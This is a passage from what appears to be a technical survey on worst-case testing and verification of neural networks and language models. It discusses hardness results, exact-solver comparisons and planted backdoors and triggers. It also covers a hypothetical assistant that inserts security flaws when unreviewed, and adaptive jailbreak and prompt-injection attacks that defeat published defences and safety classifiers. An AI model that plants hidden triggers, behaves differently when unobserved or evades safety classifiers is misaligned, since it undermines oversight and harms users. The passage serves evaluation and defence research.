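Anderson and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with 15 pieces of 15 linear functions each, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s. Checking one picture at one size of change took 0.48 seconds on average, while α,β-CROWN took 3.67 seconds on an ordinary network of similar accuracy. Anderson and colleagues prove that every ReLU network can be written in this form, but leave efficient conversion to future work. An ordinary network may need an enormous number of pieces, and the hardness results below make it very unlikely that every network can be converted efficiently.

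### Covering every input

Testing finitely many inputs can bound the worst case if the loss can't change much between them. Suppose each input has two coordinates between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, where the distance between two inputs is the larger of their two coordinate differences. Suppose we divide the square into cells 0.02 wide and test the centre of each. Every input is within 0.01 of a tested one, so its loss is at most 0.1 higher than that input's. The highest loss found in these 50 × 50 = 2,500 tests, plus 0.1, is therefore an upper bound on the worst case.

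The spike network's steepest slope is 1,000, so it takes 10,000 evenly spaced tests to determine its maximum to within 0.1. Without a known limit on the slope, the same tests could miss a narrower spike.

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so the same grid has 50⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10¹³³². A cleverer arrangement doesn't help. Each test covers a cube 0.02 wide, and at least 50⁷⁸⁴ such cubes are necessary to fill the space. Less ambitious goals are still out of reach:

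| What the tester wants to show | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Maximum to within 0.1, two coordinates | 2,500 |
| Maximum to within 0.1, all 784-pixel pictures | about 10¹³³² |
| Maximum to within 0.1, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to one picture | 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| Loss never above 1, all 784-pixel pictures, if every test finds a loss of 0 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| Maximum to within 0.1, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel to one picture | 1 |

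The fourth row requires less computation than the second because a loss of 0 at one tested input rules out a loss above 1 at any input within 0.1 of it. Branch and bound uses the same principle when it discards large regions at once.

The last row repeats the steepest-slope bound, which is a practical certificate if someone can prove that the slope is small. Anderson and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to compute slope bounds tight enough to give meaningful guarantees.

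Sinha and colleagues use covering to extend a guarantee from sampled pictures to the whole population, and they cover the set of possible models instead of the set of inputs. The number of points needed again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they acknowledge that their measure can become prohibitively large for deep networks.

There are finitely many texts of limited length, so in principle a tester could check them all without needing a slope. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Much shorter strings are manageable. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester running 10,000 prompts a second could try every two-token addition to one request in about three days. Finding no failures would prove that this small set contains none, provided the judge made no mistakes. Three-token additions would take about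 400 years. Covering offers no obvious shortcut, since a one-token change, such as adding "not", can reverse what a prompt asks for.

### Why no efficient method works on every network

Complexity theory gives reasons to think that this much computation is unavoidable in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case the adversarial example itself. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

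The proof uses networks that evaluate logical formulas. If a and b are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then "a or b" equals

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

and "and" and "not" are just as simple. It is therefore possible to build a classifier whose label changes only if the input encodes values that make a given formula true. Finding an adversarial example then means solving the formula. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and it may be true for only one of them.

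Certifying that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, and it is coNP-complete. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If so, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness of any kind, including lists of multipliers and branch-and-bound trees. An input that causes a failure is always a short proof of that failure.

Choosing weights that make a classifier robust is harder still. Marro and Lombardi prove that, even for a single input, the problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ. Under a standard conjecture, a developer who could instantly solve every NP problem still couldn't solve this one efficiently. For an exchange method, this means a perfect inner search would not make choosing the weights easy. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry between attack and defence helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may,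 but weak evaluation also explains many of these failures, as Uesato and colleagues' results showed.

They also describe a defence that avoids the training problem by checking inputs during use. The system runs an exact attack on each input and flags the input if any change of size up to ε would alter its label. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′ by at most ε and the label changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the system flags x′. The guarantee requires solving an NP-complete problem for every input. If the system uses a gradient search instead of an exact attack, the flags are still correct, but an unflagged input could be adversarial.

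### Failures that no efficient test detects

Inspecting a network's weights can't be relied on to reveal hidden failures either, though it might expose a network built to encode a logical formula. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can arrange for every input to have a failing input close by, without any efficient test being able to tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. The result holds for any classifier if testers can only query it, and for certain networks with one hidden layer even if testers have all the weights and the training data.

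This limits certificates as well as searches. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier examines the weights of one of these one-hidden-layer networks. It can't certify the tampered version, since that version has adversarial examples. If it certified untampered networks noticeably more often, it would be an efficient test for tampering, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify almost all untampered networks too, including any that are perfectly robust. Ordinary accuracy tests don't help, because the failing inputs almost never turn up by chance.

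The theorem concerns deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show that honest training produces hidden failures. The version that withstands inspection of the weights also covers networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such hidden failures can survive further training.

One partial remedy is to change the model instead of inspecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a procedure that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. Two nearby inputs have largely overlapping sets of noisy versions, so their averages can't differ much, whatever is hidden in the model. If we average the spike network over all inputs within 0.1, its maximum drops from 1 to 0.005. As long as the original outputs are between 0 and 1, the slope of any such average is at most 5. Fifty evenly spaced tests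 would therefore bound the averaged network's maximum to within 0.1, compared with 10,000 for the original.

The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. It does not protect against an attacker who knows the noise level and can make larger changes unnoticed. The tester also has to estimate each average from samples, which adds statistical error.

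### Whether trained networks are easier

All these hardness results are about the worst case over networks. Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely those networks are to arise in practice. They point to special cases with fast exact methods, including classifiers based on quadratic functions. Proofs about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data, and they consider such proofs very difficult outside specific cases.

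Their own experiments give some support to the view that trained networks are easier. They ran an exact solver on image classifiers with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, looking for the nearest adversarial example to each test picture. The solver reached a proven optimum for 88% of the MNIST examples and 84% of the CIFAR-10 ones. But the networks were tiny, and the solver runs and the attacks used for comparison together took about 45,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

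Marro and Lombardi counter that the two sources of difficulty in their proofs are also present in practice. Networks can learn functions as complicated as logical formulas, and robustness is a claim about every nearby input. They add that a similar theoretical gap in difficulty separates two kinds of problem in logic, and the harder kind is also much harder in practice.

If a sound verifier finishes on a network, its bound holds despite these theorems, however hard other networks are to verify. But even if most networks of a kind have been easy to verify, a tester can't assume the next one will be. A tampered network can pass every efficient test that an honest one passes, so a search may find nothing in either. Whether this matters depends partly on who trained the model. A developer who controlled the whole training process, including the random numbers, has little reason to fear deliberate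 tampering. A customer who received the weights from someone else has to trust the supplier or use a safeguard that works even if the model is compromised.

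## Experiments on small networks whose true worst case is known

On a small enough network, an exact solver can find the worst allowed input and prove that no other is worse. Researchers can then measure how far an attack on the same network falls short of that worst case and how far a dual bound exceeds it. All the experiments below date from before 2025, so their solving times and network sizes are out of date, but they are still useful because few tests of attacks have a known right answer. One of the earliest, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), compared a single attack with exact answers on two networks and 90 examples, and the solver timed out on some of the examples.

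### Adversarial error measured exactly

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, solved the exact integer program for ReLU networks. Their verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's input, then tightens the bounds with a slower linear program so that fewer neurons could be either active or inactive. It also discards any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest. For each image, the solver either finds an allowed change that causes an error or proves that there is none.

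They applied this to the MNIST network for which Wong and Kolter had certified an error of 5.8%, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, and checking all 10,000 test pictures took about ten hours on eight processors. The result was

4.11% (found by gradient search) ≤ 4.38% (exact) ≤ 5.82% (dual bound)

In other words, the network fails on 438 pictures. The attack found 411 of them, and the dual bound left 582 pictures uncertified.

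Tjeng and colleagues repeated this with three more networks of the same design, each trained for larger changes. The last column below is the share of breakable pictures that the attack missed, counting only pictures that the network classifies correctly when unchanged.

| Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary error | Found by attack | Exact | Dual bound | Breakable pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
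| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 43% |

In every row, the attack's error rate is closer to the true worst case than the dual bound is. But the error rates make the attack look better than it is, because they include pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. At 0.4, the attack broke 1,309 of the 2,285 pictures left for it to break.

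Most of the misses were on pictures where the smallest change that makes the network fail was close to the limit. When that change was well below the limit, the attack nearly always succeeded, and its success rate fell sharply as the change approached the limit. Tjeng and colleagues expected this, because fewer starting points lead to a failure when the failures are near the edge of the allowed set. They used one random start per picture for this analysis, so restarts would probably have recovered some of the misses. They also point out that somebody could exploit the pattern by training a network to have as many failures as possible just inside the limit, which would make it look robust under attack when it isn't.

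The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues was less accurate than the attack on an adversarially trained network with 400 hidden neurons. The exact worst-case error was 9.74%. The attack found an error of 9.03%, and the dual method gave an upper bound of 15.41%. The bound was therefore 5.67 percentage points too high, about eight times the attack's shortfall of 0.71 points.

The solver did not finish on every network. On the one that Raghunathan and colleagues had certified at 35%, it narrowed the true error only to between 14.4% and 30.8%, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture. Their relaxation had certified 372 of the pictures on which the solver timed out, and counting those lowers the upper bound to about 27%. The gradient search that Tjeng and colleagues ran on this network found an error of 11.5%, while the one in the original paper had found 15–16%, so how close a search gets to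 the true error depends partly on who runs it.

### Distance to the nearest failure

A tester can also set no limit on the size of the change and search for the smallest change that makes the network fail. Any failure an attack finds is at least as far from the original picture as the nearest failure, so the attack can only overestimate the smallest distance. Marro and Lombardi, whose hardness theorems concern this same problem, measured the overestimate in 2023.

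They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, using three designs and three training methods for each dataset. They ran seven attacks, one of which only adds random noise, on about 2,250 test pictures per dataset, and for each picture kept the failure closest to the original. They then ran Tjeng and colleagues' solver for up to two hours per picture to find the true distance to the nearest failure, measured as the largest change to any pixel.

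| Average overestimate of the distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine networks, slower attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| All nine networks, faster attack settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Best single network, either setting | 1.51% | 0.18% |
| Worst single network, either setting | 9.50% | 4.42% |

The overestimate was also predictable. A straight line relating the attacks' distance to the true distance accounted, on average, for more than 99% of the variation between pictures (R² above 0.99). The lowest R² for any network was 0.977.

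These figures fit the earlier finding about misses near the limit. If the attacks overestimate every distance by 5%, a tester with a limit of 0.1 will miss only pictures whose true distance is between about 0.095 and 0.1. The number of pictures in that range depends on the network, so a small error in distance can still cause a large error in the failure rate.

An average can also hide large errors on individual pictures. On MNIST, a tenfold overestimate for one picture would raise a network's average by only about half a percentage point. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the attacks were off by more than 1/255, the smallest difference in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store, for just over half of the pictures.

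### Which attacks mattered

Marro and Lombardi also tested the attacks separately and removed them from the pool one at a time. The figures here are for the slower settings.

| Attacks used | Overestimate, MNIST | Overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| All except Brendel and Bethge's | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Projected gradient search alone | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack alone | 18.5% | 509% |
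| Random noise alone | 414% | 1,207% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack follows the boundary between two labels. On MNIST, removing it from the pool worsened the results more than removing any other attack. On CIFAR-10 it was nearly useless by itself, and it did much worse with the slower settings (509%) than with the faster ones (51%). A tester who had tried it only on CIFAR-10 might well have dropped it. Without exact answers, a tester can tell that a pool is missing something only when a new attack finds a closer failure.

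The nearest failure found with random noise was about five times as far away as the true nearest failure on MNIST and thirteen times as far on CIFAR-10. Removing both noise and the single-step gradient attack from the full pool barely changed its results.

### Using attacks in place of certificates

Marro and Lombardi argue that strong attacks could replace certificates where proofs take too much computation, though without formal guarantees. They reason that a robustness check needs only the distance to the nearest failure, not the failure itself. An attack that always overestimated this distance by 10% would be as good as an exact solver for many purposes, because a tester could correct for the error.

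They tested such a correction by fitting a line to pictures with known distances and checking it on pictures they had held back. The line was meant to exceed the true distance for only 1% of pictures, and for those a tester who relied on it would call the picture safer than it is. Across 36 combinations of network and attack settings, the line exceeded the true distance for 0.9% to 1.3% of pictures in 35 combinations and for 4.1% in the other. A second line, meant to exceed the true distance for 99% of pictures, did so for only about 90% on one network. That kind of error produces false alarms rather than missed failures.

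This is a good result for a tester who can run an exact solver on a few hundred pictures but not on the whole test set. The guarantee is statistical and covers new pictures drawn in the same way as the calibration pictures, but an attacker can choose to start from the 1% that the line gets wrong. The tester also needs exact distances for the network being tested, because a line fitted to one network has no guarantee on another.

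Even here, the solver didn't prove its answer optimal for every picture, so some exact distances were missing. Marro and Lombardi left those pictures out, which excluded 44% of the pictures on one CIFAR-10 network. Pictures that are hard for the solver may also be hard for attacks, which would make the averages too favourable. The setting was favourable in other ways too. The search for networks that were both reasonably accurate and solvable took about four months, and tuning the attacks took about three.

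### The convex relaxation barrier

The dual bounds in these comparisons took little compute, so better multipliers or tighter ranges might have closed the gap by lowering the upper bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that there is a limit to how much such improvements can tighten the bound.

They consider every method that relaxes a network one activation at a time, as the triangle does for a ReLU. The tightest such method replaces each activation function's graph with the smallest convex set that contains it. They prove that its bound equals the best value of Dvijotham and colleagues' dual. This was already known for ReLU networks, and they extend it to sigmoid, tanh and several other functions. No choice of multipliers can therefore give a tighter bound than the tightest relaxation of this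 kind, and that limit is the *barrier*. For the two neurons that cancel, the barrier is ½, while the true maximum is 0.

To locate the barrier in trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron, then one more for each wrong label. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The networks in the table below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify MNIST digits. The exact solver had an hour per picture, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time.

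| Trained | Allowed change | Ordinary error | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.02 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Against gradient search | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against the fast dual | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Against the fast dual | 0.3 | 39.2% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

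The fast dual is Wong and Kolter's single backward pass. On the normally trained network, solving the relaxation exactly lowered the upper bound on the error by almost 9 percentage points, but the bound was still at least 13 points above the true error.

Salman and colleagues also compared distances, using ten pictures for each network. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's distance was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times, and on MNIST networks trained against the fast dual it was less than 1.5 times. The exact measurements suggest that these gaps arise mostly because the certified distance is too small. Gradient search alone overestimated MNIST distances by 11% on Marro and Lombardi's networks. If the same held here, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that the true distance was still about 1.35 times the certified one. Tjeng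 and colleagues found directly that, on small MNIST networks without robust training, the best certified distance could be less than half the true one.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation separately. A verifier can get past it by treating several neurons together. If it treats the cancelling pair as one unit, it can use the fact that the two outputs are always equal, and the bound is 0. Salman and colleagues list a semidefinite relaxation that links neurons within a layer, and a method that relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it. Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. Salman and colleagues say that none of these methods is strictly better than the ordinary relaxation, since each trades speed for accuracy.

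The current leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses several of these ideas. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, it combines branch and bound with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. It can also use integer programming for smaller networks. The 2019 barrier therefore limits one computationally light component of a modern verifier.

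### How much of the gap came from the relaxation

On most of these networks, the attack came close to the true worst-case error but the relaxation did not. For the normally trained network with input changes of up to 0.02, the attack and the best relaxation differ by 16.4 points. Even if the true error is at the top of the solver's range, the relaxation's overestimate accounts for 79% of that gap.

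The networks trained against the fast dual are an exception. With input changes of up to 0.3, the attack underestimated the worst-case error by 2.6 points, while the best relaxation overestimated it by only 0.3. That training makes the relaxation tight, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the attack. A tester who trusted the attack over the relaxation because of results on other networks would have been wrong here.

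For some networks, the true worst-case error is still unknown. When Salman and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 on the normally trained network, the attack found an error of 53.4%, the exact solver only narrowed the true figure to between 53.4% and 94.0%, and the best relaxation gave an upper bound of 98.0%. The attack may have found every failure, or it may have missed up to 40.6 percentage points of error. Its success on the solved cases may not carry over to this one, because those cases were easy enough to solve exactly.

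One experiment offers some support for that assumption. Tjeng and colleagues had narrowed the true error of Raghunathan and colleagues' network only to 14.4–30.8%. They then set its smallest weights to zero (80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second). Its ordinary error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the solver timed out on 3% of the pictures instead of 16%, and the range for the true error shrank to 15.0–18.3%. This proves nothing about the original network, because changing the weights made it a different network, but it suggests that much of the original range came from the solver running out of time rather than from failures nobody had found.

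### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Exact solving time depends less on a network's size than on how many of its ReLUs could be either on or off. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture. The network trained against Wong and Kolter's bound averaged 121 such ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to solve, while the one trained against gradient search averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

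Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, but for a typical picture only about 1,900 of them could be either on or off, and the solver reached its time limit on just 0.31% of pictures. But this network had been specially trained to be certifiable, and it misclassified 73% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of pictures correctly. Few of the networks with exact answers would be deployed in practice.

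It isn't clear whether this makes attacks look better or worse than they are. A network with few doubtful ReLUs is close to linear around each picture, which should help a gradient search. Yet the attack fell furthest behind the exact answer on networks of this kind when the allowed changes were large. On more accurate networks, attacks could come closer to the exact answer or fall further behind it, and a larger exact experiment on a similarly inaccurate network wouldn't show which.

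### Networks built to hide their failures

A calibration also assumes that the new model's failures are about as easy to find as the old models' failures. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks for which this assumption is false. They wanted to catch verifiers' false proofs, which are easy to overlook when nobody has a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou claimed to have proved every property tested on a set of vision transformers. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of these properties, and the proofs only later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

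To plant a failure, Zhou and colleagues choose a random allowed change to a picture and train the network to give the changed picture a particular wrong label. They also run gradient attacks during this training and train the network to resist the changes these attacks find. Afterward, they run a stronger attack and discard every picture on which it succeeds. This left 206 hidden failures in 26 networks, which include fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs.

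On those 206 pictures, the true adversarial error is 100% and the filtering attack's success rate is 0%. The 0% is a result of the filtering, so it doesn't measure how often attacks fail on ordinary networks. But a tester can't rely on a correction learned on ordinary networks, such as one for a 5% overestimate, to reveal the problem. Exact verifiers didn't always reveal it either, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

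Hiding the failures took some care. Attacks found the planted point more easily when the network strongly preferred the wrong label there, so Zhou and colleagues trained for only a small preference. Training also converged poorly until they kept attacks from several recent rounds instead of just the latest. These difficulties are weak evidence that ordinary training won't often hide failures this well by accident, and that severe failures are harder to hide from a gradient search than marginal ones. They are not evidence about how well a developer could hide failures deliberately with better methods, such as Goldwasser and colleagues' cryptographic backdoors.

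A tester could make a similar comparison for a language model using two-token additions to a request. There are few enough of these to try them all and then check whether a jailbreak search finds the ones that work. This would not show how well the search does on long prompts.

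## Attack searches on language models that missed failures known or later found to exist

Nobody can try every prompt of realistic length, so researchers cannot compare a jailbreak search's results with the exact worst case. They instead learn what a search missed by running it on a test built to include a failing input, or when a stronger attack later breaks a model that had passed.

### Tests with a guaranteed answer

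Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two of the best automated text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on open chatbots. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and aimed to make the chatbot produce toxic words. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic answers, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

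Carlini and colleagues tested whether attacks miss inputs that exist by building test cases with known solutions. They started with text that nearly always has the same continuation, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". They put other tokens in front of it, trying every sequence of a given length (or a million random ones if there were too many), and recorded what GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, produced next. They then made the rarest output the target. Because this brute-force search had already found an input that produced the target, any attack that found none had missed a known solution.

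The target outputs were harmless, and about one input sequence in a million produced them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses succeed about 63% of the time. Random guessing could therefore have solved most of these tests, though this doesn't compare the methods at equal compute. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because brute force takes too much compute on larger models. They argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on aligned models, which are harder to attack.

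Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. Gradient search over the pixels produced the toxic output they wanted every time. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so Vicuna did have failing inputs. But a picture reaches the language model as numbers that perhaps no sequence of words would produce, so this didn't prove that a failing text existed. They conjectured that better text attacks would find one.

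Later results support them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report that an attack that rephrases requests using persuasion techniques got Vicuna to comply with all 50 harmful requests they tried, according to a language-model judge. (By the same judge, Vicuna complied with 12 of the 50 without any attack.)

### Planted triggers

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches on models with a planted failure that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Three of the models give wrong answers to science questions if the prompt contains a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). The two search methods were GCG, a widely used gradient attack, and EPO, which adds a penalty for text that doesn't read naturally. Both swapped tokens to make the known bad behaviour more likely, but had no information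 about the trigger.

| Planted trigger | Recovered by EPO | Recovered by GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Log entries that suggest an audit | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Graham and colleagues scored about 50 outputs per method, so the successes number two or three at most, and the difference between EPO and GCG means little. The gradient searches failed on problems small enough to solve by brute force. At 10,000 prompts a second, a tester could try every one-token password in five seconds and every two-token password in about three days.

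According to Graham and colleagues, the search failed on longer passwords because it got no signal until the whole password was in place. Gradient searches fail on the spike network for the same reason.

A search can miss the trigger and still find other failures. Some of the models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password, and EPO sometimes got them to comply without it, for example by switching to a different task. EPO therefore succeeded in showing that these models can fail, but a developer who fixed only the failures it found would have left the password working.

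EPO did much better with a different target. Graham and colleagues used examples of the audit trigger to train a simple detector on the model's internal activity, then searched for text that activated the detector. This produced the planted behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. The search method was the same, so the earlier failure came largely from the choice of target. But a tester looking for an unknown trigger has no examples to train a detector on.

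### Eliciting bad contexts

Finding planted triggers is a simplified version of a broader problem called *eliciting bad contexts*, in which a model behaves well in every context that testers try but would behave badly in another that nobody has found. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code during testing and insert a security flaw only when its input suggests that nobody will review the work. Testers want a method that starts from the harmless context and produces the harmful one.

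A tester can easily check a candidate input by running the model and reading the output, so the difficulty is all in finding an input that makes the model fail. If something inside the model represents the condition under which it would misbehave, access to its weights and activations should help with the search, as it did with the audit detector. No general method for this exists yet.

It is also hard to say which contexts should count. With enough optimisation, an attacker can make most current models produce almost any text, so nearly all of them would fail a requirement that no bad context exist, including models that would never misbehave in ordinary use. Worst-case loss over all inputs doesn't distinguish a context that reveals a tendency from one that merely forces an output. Graham and colleagues prefer fluent text, partly because it is more likely to occur in deployment. This excludes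 strings of nonsense tokens but not the many jailbreaks that are fluent.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Attack searches missed failures in image classifiers before they did in language models. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. The original evaluations had often used attacks that ignored the defence, rather than *adaptive* attacks, which are designed around it. For images, an adaptive attack usually required a person to write some code and run a gradient search that took little compute. Uesato and colleagues, for example, broke the PixelDefend defence with a stronger search.

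Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Many researchers reuse a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts, or run a generic automated attack on a small budget. To show how much this matters, they re-evaluated 12 published defences. Some of these target jailbreaks, and others target *prompt injections*, which are instructions that a third party hides in text the model will read, such as an email.

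For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The options were gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and a public contest with over 500 human participants.

Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt, while the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time. For another defence, which trains the model on example attacks, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate model that screens for injections, did better than most, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. The search's success rates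 are also lower bounds on how often attacks can succeed, so PIGuard could be as weak as the rest.

On a subset of the cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. The combined effort of many contestants isn't comparable to one automated search, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search at finding jailbreaks.

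The study gives good reason to distrust the original evaluations, but it doesn't show how much these defences slow a real attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation and did not set out to measure how much each break required. They think the screening models are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for harmful content, according to UK AISI. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that defeats the classifiers even though the attacker sees only whether the system blocked each input. Automated search did worse than people in the earlier comparison but better here, so a tester who relies on only one of them can miss failures the other would find.

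### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

Nguyen and colleagues show that ranking models or attacks by such figures can be badly misleading. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the answers with three judges. The first judge counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing.

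| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused nor helped. The classifier isn't consistently stricter or more lenient than the language-model judge, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for the difference. We also can't tell how accurate any of the judges is without independent labels for each answer.

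The budget matters as much as the judge. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat nested fiction by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and nested fiction got only one. With at most five answers each, it trailed by 50 points. (The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal.)

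Even repeating an unmodified request can produce results that look like a successful attack. When Llama 2 was asked each of the 50 unmodified requests once, the language-model judge found that it complied with none. After 100 answers to each request at an ordinary sampling setting, the same judge counted 25 of the 50 as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues had seen a similar effect with fewer answers and much more random sampling.

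Studies also differ in their *threat model*, the assumptions about what the attacker can see, know and change. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the final text. Their search beat MELON, one of the 12 defences, 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Two published rates are comparable only if the requests, judge, number of answers and threat model all match, which rarely happens unless one team ran both tests.

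### Deployed models

Testers of deployed models increasingly report how much effort it took to break them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested, though the effort varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and over 7 hours on the second. The expert could use a publicly known weakness on the first model but needed a new attack for the second.

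This forty-fold increase is between two models in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that a single model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. He says this is how a model can look very robust in its system card (the developer's safety report) and still produce toxic answers that users post online soon after release. More capable models also weren't reliably harder to break, as UK AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public contest.

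Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave a similar account in early 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. His colleagues had broken the model every time they tested its safeguards, although it was taking them longer. He also described a long collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI that found many more jailbreaks than a pre-release test of normal length could have. A short test that finds only two or three problems may therefore have found so few mainly because it was short.

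The pattern has continued with more recent models. CybersecAsia, a technology news site, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic then updated its safety classifier and claims that it blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack and doesn't measure the failure rate for attacks nobody has tried.

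The best result for the defenders comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. The group combined known jailbreak techniques to build several hundred thousand prompts and ran them against four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

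| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in the weakest domain, $58 for every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
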